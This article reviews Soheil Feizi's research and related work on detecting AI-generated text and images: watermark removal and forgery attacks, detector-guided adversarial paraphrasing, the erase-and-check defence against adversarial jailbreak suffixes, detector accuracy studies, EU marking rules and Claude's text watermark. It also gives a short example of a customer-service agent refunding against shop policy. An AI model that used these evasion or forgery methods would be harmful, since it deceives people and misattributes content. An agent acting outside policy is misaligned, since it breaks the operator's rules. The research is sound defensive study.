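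Saberi and colleagues used an older kind of attack against image watermarks. They trained an ordinary image classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures until it could tell them apart with over 99.8% accuracy. They then computed adversarial changes that fooled this classifier, and the same changes fooled the real detector. Changing pixel values by at most 2/255 reduced TreeRing's AUROC to 0.14. The AUROC could fall below 0.5 because the attack also made unmarked pictures look marked. The attack worked on StegaStamp only when the changes reached 12/255, which can leave visible traces.

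This attacker doesn't need to query the detector, but does need thousands of pictures marked with the same key. The detector's owner can partly counter the attack by purifying every picture before checking it. This raised TreeRing's AUROC from 0.035 to 0.891 against changes of 4/255, but the AUROC reached only 0.531 against changes of 8/255.

### Forged marks and deepfake classifiers

Forging a watermark took less work than removing one. The group used each watermarking method to mark a picture of random noise, then blended that picture into a real photograph. The detector often found the mark and flagged the photograph as AI-generated. Detection performance dropped for every method tested, and RivaGAN resisted the attack best. As with text, an attacker could use this to falsely attribute offensive material to a particular company, if the company's tool will mark a picture the attacker supplies.

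Classifiers that detect deepfakes without a watermark face a related limit. Saberi and colleagues add noise of size σ to the classifier's internal representation of an image and call the classifier robust if its answer rarely changes. If the answer never changes, their bound is the AUROC limit from the text paper, with erf(W/(2√2·σ)) in place of the total variation distance. Here W measures how far apart real and fake images lie in the representation. If W equals σ, AUROC can't exceed 0.81. On a standard dataset of real and manipulated faces, the classifiers that tolerated more noise did have lower AUROC. But the bound applies to one representation at a time, and another network might place real and fake faces farther apart and so tolerate more noise without losing accuracy.

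The paper still describes designing a robust watermark as "a challenging, but not necessarily impossible task". The watermark would have to change the picture substantially, resist a simple classifier trained to spot it, and not carry over to another picture when someone blends in noise from a marked one.

Later tests found similar weaknesses. *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?* (2024) covers twelve watermarking methods, some of which add much the same pattern to every picture. Averaging many marked pictures blurs their contents together and leaves the pattern, which an attacker can then subtract. Adding the pattern extracted from TreeRing pictures to clean images also forged the watermark convincingly. As remedies, the paper proposes adapting the watermark to each picture and using several keys. Bradbury, a technology journalist writing for the security company Malwarebytes,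 quotes another team's conclusion that watermarking is "not a viable defense against deepfakes".

A watermark is even harder to secure if the public can check it. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) considers a mark that nobody can forge, that survives editing and that anyone can detect. These aims conflict in practice, because an attacker with a public detector can keep adjusting a picture until the detector's result changes. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that watermarking is no "silver bullet" but can play a crucial role against deception. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a review by Young, Vaughan and colleagues that Microsoft published in January 2026, compares watermarking with cryptographically signed records of a file's origin and with fingerprints that match a picture to a known original.

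### A certificate for chatbot prompts

Feizi also continued working on certified defences. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can sometimes get an answer by adding meaningless-looking tokens to the request. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Aounon Kumar, Feizi and colleagues proposed a defence called erase-and-check, which guarantees that additions up to a chosen length can't hide a request that a safety filter would otherwise catch.

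The safety filter is a separate model that labels a prompt harmful or safe. To protect against up to 20 tokens added at the end, erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter labels any version harmful, the system rejects the prompt. When an attacker has added no more than 20 tokens, one of these versions is the original request. If the filter labels that request harmful, no such suffix can get it through.

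The detection rate on attacked prompts is therefore at least as high as the filter's rate on the same harmful prompts without an attack, and a developer can measure the filter's rate directly. As in the group's defences against poisoned data and altered pixels, the proof relies on removing parts of the input. Those defences took a majority vote, but here one harmful label is enough to reject the prompt.

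Protection against a suffix of 20 tokens takes 21 runs of the filter. If the attacker may insert a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, a prompt of 100 tokens needs 1,811 runs. If the added tokens may be scattered through the same prompt, allowing for three takes 166,751 runs, and allowing for 20 takes more than 10²⁰. Kumar and colleagues also offered faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts, but these carry no guarantee.

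False alarms are another drawback, since every shortened version gives the filter one more chance to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because the versions are very similar to one another.

The certificate covers only added tokens. It does not cover attacks that reword the request, embed it in a long story or spread it over several messages, or requests that the filter fails to recognize even without added tokens. In 2024, the group also published BEAST, a fast attack on language models.

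### What Feizi told the public

The text and watermark papers made Feizi a regular source for journalists. His statements about tools that his group or others had tested are much better supported than his statements about whether detection is possible at all.

In a May 2023 University of Maryland interview, *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?*, Feizi said current detectors "aren't reliable in practical scenarios" and that paraphrasing reduced even the best one from 100% accuracy to a coin flip. The final version of the text paper supports the warning, but it doesn't show that paraphrasing always reduces accuracy to chance. In one test, OpenAI's larger detector still caught most of the rewritten passages. Feizi was especially worried about false accusations against students. In the University of Maryland's *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools*, he said these are more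 likely if English is the student's second language.

In October 2023, Feizi told Wired that his group had broken all of the image watermarks it tested, which did not include SynthID. TRAILS, a research institute to which he belongs, reprinted the article as *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*. In March 2024, he commented on new attacks on text watermarks in MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text*. Researchers at ETH Zürich had worked out the approximate rules of five watermarks by querying watermarked language models many times. They could then forge a watermark about 80% of the time and remove one about 85% of the time. Feizi said the results confirmed the earlier problems in more advanced models, and he urged caution about using such detectors on a large scale.

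He made a more sweeping claim about detection in principle in the May 2023 interview, saying that "theoretically, you can never reliably say" whether a person or an AI wrote a random sentence, because the distributions of human and AI text are so close. The theorem supports this only if they are in fact close, which is most plausible for a single sentence. Furong Huang, a Maryland colleague and a co-author of Chakraborty's paper, replied in the same interview with that paper's argument for longer samples, and added that detectors would improve with more training examples. She also expected models to have difficulty imitating the variety of human writing.

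Feizi told Wired that there was "no hope" for subtle image watermarks. In Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?* (2023), he said that they would never become reliable. He made a broader claim to The Verge, calling AI disinformation "theoretically impossible to be solved reliably", according to the University of Maryland's *Watermarks Aren’t the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation*. His paper does not prove a claim that general. Its bound is strong only when a mark is small compared with the noise an attacker can add, and it leaves open the possibility of a robust watermark.

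He also told Tech Brew that an unreliable watermark provides "zero information". That would be literally true only if a detector flagged marked and unmarked pictures equally often. Most people who share an AI-generated picture don't run it through a diffusion model first, so a detector can still recognize the mark. Feizi's point is stronger when someone has a reason to cheat, because a missing mark then proves little and a forged one can mislead.

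Several researchers defended watermarks as useful despite their limits. Goldstein told Wired that "it's OK to have a system that can only detect some things", and that watermarks can catch less skilled fakers even if experts evade them. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley said nobody expects watermarking to be enough alone, but that combining it with other methods makes convincing fakes harder to produce. Nikola Jovanović, who worked on the ETH Zürich attacks, told MIT Technology Review, "If it's better than nothing, it is still useful." He still considered watermarks the most promising way to detect AI-generated content.

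Feizi's practical advice was closer to this position than his quotations suggest. In the May 2023 interview, he accepted that detectors don't have to be foolproof, only harder to break, and he recommended extra checks such as verified phone numbers and patterns of account behaviour. He opposed banning chatbots. According to TRAILS, he told The Washington Post that schools should teach students to use them instead of policing their use. In early 2024, he warned in a Washington Examiner article that states such as China or Iran could strip watermarks from AI-generated pictures or add them to real ones. TRAILS reprinted the article as *Don’t Count on Watermarking to Prevent Artificial Intelligence Deepfake Election Chaos*. He suggested that social media platforms link each picture to its source so users could judge who had posted it.

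Later that year, by his own account, Feizi testified on AI safety and reliability before the US House Bipartisan Task Force on AI, a group of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. The task force published its 273-page report on December 17, 2024. According to *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025), the task force proposed no single solution for synthetic content and relied on both public media literacy and technical tools.

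## 2025 to 2026: stronger attacks, better detectors and compulsory watermarks

By 2025, a single rewrite no longer reliably fooled the newest detectors. One of them, RADAR, had trained against a paraphrasing model and caught slightly more AI text after a simple rewrite than before. Feizi's group responded with a stronger attack in *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025), using one detector to guide a rewrite that evaded seven others.

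### Paraphrasing guided by a detector

In adversarial paraphrasing, a second model rewrites an AI-generated passage with guidance from a detector. The detector scores the candidates for each next token, and the model keeps the one that makes the text look most human. The attacker doesn't need to train anything or know which detector will check the result. The group argues that the attack works across detectors because good detectors must all avoid flagging human writing, so they end up with similar statistical profiles of it, and text that fits one profile tends to fit the others.

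Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on 2,000 AI texts and on watermarked passages of up to about 600 tokens. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. OpenAI's larger 2019 detector guided the rewrites in the last column.

| Detector | No rewrite | One plain rewrite | Three plain rewrites | One guided rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's larger detector | 16.3% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
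| OpenAI's smaller detector | 18.2% | 11.9% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 58.5% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 11.7% | 4.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Green-list watermark | 100.0% | 29.5% | 15.5% | 13.1% |
| Unigram watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 42.4% | 29.4% |

On average, the guided rewrite cut the detection rate by 88%, compared with 30% for one plain rewrite. That average somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because five of the eight detectors caught less than a third of the AI text before any rewriting. The results for MAGE and the two watermarks are more informative. Against the green-list watermark, the guided rewrite did little better than three plain ones, probably because that watermark depends on which tokens appear rather than how human they look. The test included no commercial detector.

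The rewritten text still differs statistically from human text. When OpenAI's larger detector scored text rewritten under its own guidance, its AUROC was 0.147, so it usually rated the rewrites as more human than real human writing. Reversing its scores would give a detector with an AUROC of 0.853 against this attack. Under the group's 2023 theorem, an AUROC that high requires a total variation distance of at least 0.46 between the rewrites and human text. Current detectors miss this difference, but a developer could train a new one to detect it. Cheng and colleagues suggest using their method to produce the training data.

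Guidance seems to have reduced quality only slightly. GPT-4o scored guided rewrites at an average of 4.48 out of 5, compared with 4.75 for one plain rewrite and 4.26 for three. The 0.27 gap between guided rewrites and one plain rewrite is unlikely to be chance across at least 100 texts. Cheng and colleagues call it statistically insignificant because the error bars overlap, but the figures they report are standard deviations, which describe how much individual texts vary. In direct comparisons, with ties allowed, GPT-4o picked the plain rewrite less than half of the time in most cases. Guided rewrites were also about as predictable to a language model as human text, while plain ones were more predictable. All three measures relied on language models, whereas the group's earlier paraphrasing study had used human raters.

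### Human writing polished by AI

Many people write a text themselves and then ask a chatbot to polish it. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) took 300 texts that people wrote before language models were common and had five models polish each one to 11 different degrees. They dropped versions that drifted too far from the original meaning and ran 12 detectors on the remaining 14,700 or so.

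Most of the detectors had false positive rates of 1% to 8% on the untouched texts. GLTR, an older statistical tool, flagged 7% of them but 41% of the texts to which GPT-4o had made only "extremely minor" changes. Commercial detectors had the same problem. After extremely minor polishing by Llama-2-7B, Pangram flagged 43% of texts and GPTZero 65%.

Those last two figures probably overstate the problem. Llama-2-7B was a small and dated model, and it seems to have changed more than Saha and Feizi asked it to. Only 744 of its 1,200 versions in this part of the study passed the check on meaning, compared with 1,152 of GPT-4o's. A more serious finding is that many detectors' results barely changed with the amount of polishing. OpenAI's larger detector flagged 48% of texts after minor changes and 52% after major ones, so its flags are almost no help in judging how much a model contributed.

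Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found much the same with newer tools in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions of those abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%. The prompt also asked for text that sounded more human, so the editing was heavier than a grammar check.

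A polished essay contains a person's ideas and some of a model's words, so asking whether it is human or AI is a badly posed question. Saha and Feizi count a flag on such an essay as a false positive, while a school that forbids AI editing would count it as correct. Better detectors can't settle this disagreement, because it is about which texts should be flagged.

A detector that withstands paraphrasing by recognizing a model's rewriting will also tend to flag student essays that a model has polished, because paraphrasing and polishing change a text in similar ways. Saha and Feizi recommend replacing the yes-or-no label with several levels of AI involvement, and having a person review any case with serious consequences. By June 2026, Pangram and GPTZero could both label a text "Mixed".

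Detector scores can change even when no AI is involved. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing, using 13 detectors. Editing lowered the AI scores from some detectors and raised them from others, and for seven of the 13 the shift was large enough to matter in practice. In an earlier experiment, from 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of those essays, the figure fell to 12%.

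### How good the best detectors have become

The detectors in Liang's experiment are now out of date. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested newer ones on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and novels, and on matching passages by four language models. Both are economists at the University of Chicago and declared no financial interest. With the threshold at the middle of its scale, the Pangram detector flagged none of the human passages and caught between 97% and 99% of the AI ones, depending on the model. Even with no errors in 1,992 passages, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 0.15%. An open-source detector trained on GPT-2 text, of the kind Feizi's group attacked in 2023, flagged 95% of the human passages at the same setting.

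Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested the versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. It asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro first for pieces in the style of particular authors and then for plain pieces on the same topics. The table shows these results alongside those of the other two studies. "Altered" text was written in imitation of an author in Epoch AI's test, and was rewritten by a "humanizer", a commercial tool for evading detectors, in the other two.

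| Study | Detector | False positive rate | Detection rate, plain AI text | Detection rate, altered AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% | 97–99% | nearly 100% for long passages |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 0.7% | 97–99.8% | mostly about 50% or lower |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 97% | 2–3% |
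| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 0% | 84–85% | 4% |

The results for plain text count against the most pessimistic reading of the 2023 theorem. Under the theorem's inequality, Epoch AI's figures imply a total variation distance close to 1 between these authors' writing and plainly prompted AI text of the same length. Sadasivan, Feizi and their colleagues had suggested that this distance would shrink as models improved, but the models of 2026 are far better than GPT-2 and their default prose is still easy to recognize. Imitation does bring AI text closer to human writing. Pangram missed 25% of the AI imitations of scientific writing, and 48% of those written by Gemini.

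In May 2026, a team that included Seth Layton and Patrick Traynor judged detectors much more harshly. According to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026), the team collected about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer security conferences before ChatGPT existed, had language models write an AI version of each, and ran five popular commercial detectors on both sets. The detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and they missed between 0.3% and 99.6% of the AI papers. Two of the five performed well until the team asked the language model to use more complex vocabulary. The team concluded that such tools are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts."

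These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The wide ranges in the Florida results come from comparing good products with bad ones, and all four studies found at least one detector that does well on unaltered text. Their results differ on altered text, where detection depends on how the text was altered. In 2025, Pangram caught almost all long passages rewritten by the humanizer StealthGPT, but in 2026 it caught hardly any of the abstracts rewritten by a rival product, Undetectable AI. The abstracts were also much shorter than the novels and résumés in the earlier test. Some of the abstracts that evaded detection may no longer have made scientific sense, which Karr and colleagues didn't check.

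The low error rates are relevant to estimating how much of a website is AI-generated, because most authors there have no reason to evade a detector. A university investigating a student has to worry about the altered texts, because it will catch a student who pasted in a chatbot's answer but miss one who paid for a humanizer, and it may accuse one who only asked a chatbot for help with the wording.

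### What a flag means

A teacher can't work out how likely it is that a flagged essay is AI-generated from the detector's error rates alone, because that also depends on how common AI-generated essays are. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works through an example with a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and has a false positive rate of 5%.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-generated. The detector flags 95 of these 100, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 human-written essays, or 495. Only 95 of the 590 flags, about 16%, are correct. If half of the essays are AI-generated, the same detector flags 4,750 of them and 250 human-written ones, and 95% of its flags are correct.

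With a lower false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag only about 10 of the 9,900 honest essays, and 91% of its flags would be right even when AI essays are rare. But this assumes that honest students never use AI for editing. If a fifth of them have a chatbot polish their essays, and the detector flags 40% of those, close to GPTZero's rate on the older abstracts, that adds 792 flags. Only about one flag in nine would then be for an essay that AI wrote outright.

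A teacher who sees "98% AI-generated" on a detector still has to do this calculation. As Schnell points out, the number might be a rescaled score or the share of sentences that look AI-like. It could be the probability that the essay is AI-generated only if the company had assumed the right share of AI essays for that teacher's class.

### Compulsory marks

While researchers argued over detectors for unmarked text, the European Union began to require companies to mark AI-generated output. Under Article 50(2) of its AI Act, the output of generative systems must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2, according to the European Commission.

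The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how companies can comply. Under the code, images, audio and video need both a digitally signed record in the file's metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Very short texts are exempt. Free-form text of more than 200 tokens must have a watermark, although according to the code it may be less reliable there than in very long text. A company may also log its model's output, as the retrieval method from 2023 requires, but the law firm PLMJ notes that logging isn't sufficient on its own.

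By November 18, 2026, 266 organizations had signed one or both parts of the code, according to the European Commission. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part on marking.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the company's method. When several next words would do equally well, a model normally picks one at random. Claude now makes that choice using a secret key and the few preceding words, and anyone who holds the key can later check whether a text fits the pattern. Unlike the green-list watermark, this method doesn't favour any set of words overall. It is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 after testing it on part of Gemini's traffic. Gemini users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally.

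According to Anthropic, the mark survives copying and pasting and will probably survive light editing, but a complete rewrite removes it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other text can make the mark undetectable. The signal is also weak in short passages, and in code and factual statements, where the model has few free choices. Jonas Geiping, a co-author of the green-list watermark, told Search Engine Journal that not every paraphrase removes a mark and that removing one from a long document takes more than a light edit.

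These limits fit what Feizi's group and its critics had measured on other watermarks. Neither of Anthropic's two explanations gives a detection rate or a false positive rate, so outsiders can't yet compare Claude's watermark with the ones in those experiments. Only approved organizations, such as regulators, news media, researchers and educational institutions, can use the text detector. This makes public scrutiny harder but also keeps the detector away from attackers.

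The mark doesn't solve the problem of polished text either. Anthropic says it can show that Claude was probably involved, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a student's essay, it may add too few words for the mark to be detected. But a translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, because Claude chooses every word, even though the ideas are the student's.

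### Feizi since 2025

In May 2025, Feizi said on CBS Saturday Morning that AI text detectors are often unreliable and that people should use them with caution in high-stakes questions of academic integrity, according to TRAILS's *Feizi Interviewed by CBS on AI Text Detectors* (2025). This claim is narrower than his 2023 remarks about what is theoretically impossible, and the later evidence on altered and polished text supports it. His current website still lists the "fundamental limits and real-world fragility" of detection and watermarking among his research themes. A 2026 conference profile, AI Engineer's *Soheil Feizi*, concludes from his work that systems for tracing content must withstand deliberate attacks. Neither the interview nor the profile discusses the EU's marking rules.

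Much of his attention has moved to the reliability of AI systems themselves. LLM-Check (2024), by Gaurang Sriramanan, Feizi and colleagues, looks for hallucinations, fluent statements that a language model has made up. Other methods compare several answers to the same question or check claims against a database. LLM-Check examines a single answer, using a language model's probabilities and internal activity as the model processes the text. The group reported that this was up to 450 times faster than some alternatives.

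Feizi founded RELAI in 2024 and is its chief scientific officer. The company works on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Its main idea is to turn every failure into a permanent test. For example, if a customer service agent refunds an order that the shop's policy excludes, the developer uses the logs to rebuild the situation as a simulation, with an artificial customer, a copy of the refund tool and an explicit rule for judging the result. The developer looks for the smallest lasting change to the model, its instructions or its stored memory that fixes the fault. The new version must also pass the tests from earlier successes, so that one repair doesn't undo another.

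Such testing gives a weaker assurance than the certificates Feizi's group began with, because a test covers only the situation it reproduces. But a certificate can't prove anything without a description of all the ways a customer might confuse a refund agent, and nobody knows how to write one. Feizi also has a commercial interest in the approach, and the conference profile gives no measurements of how well it works.
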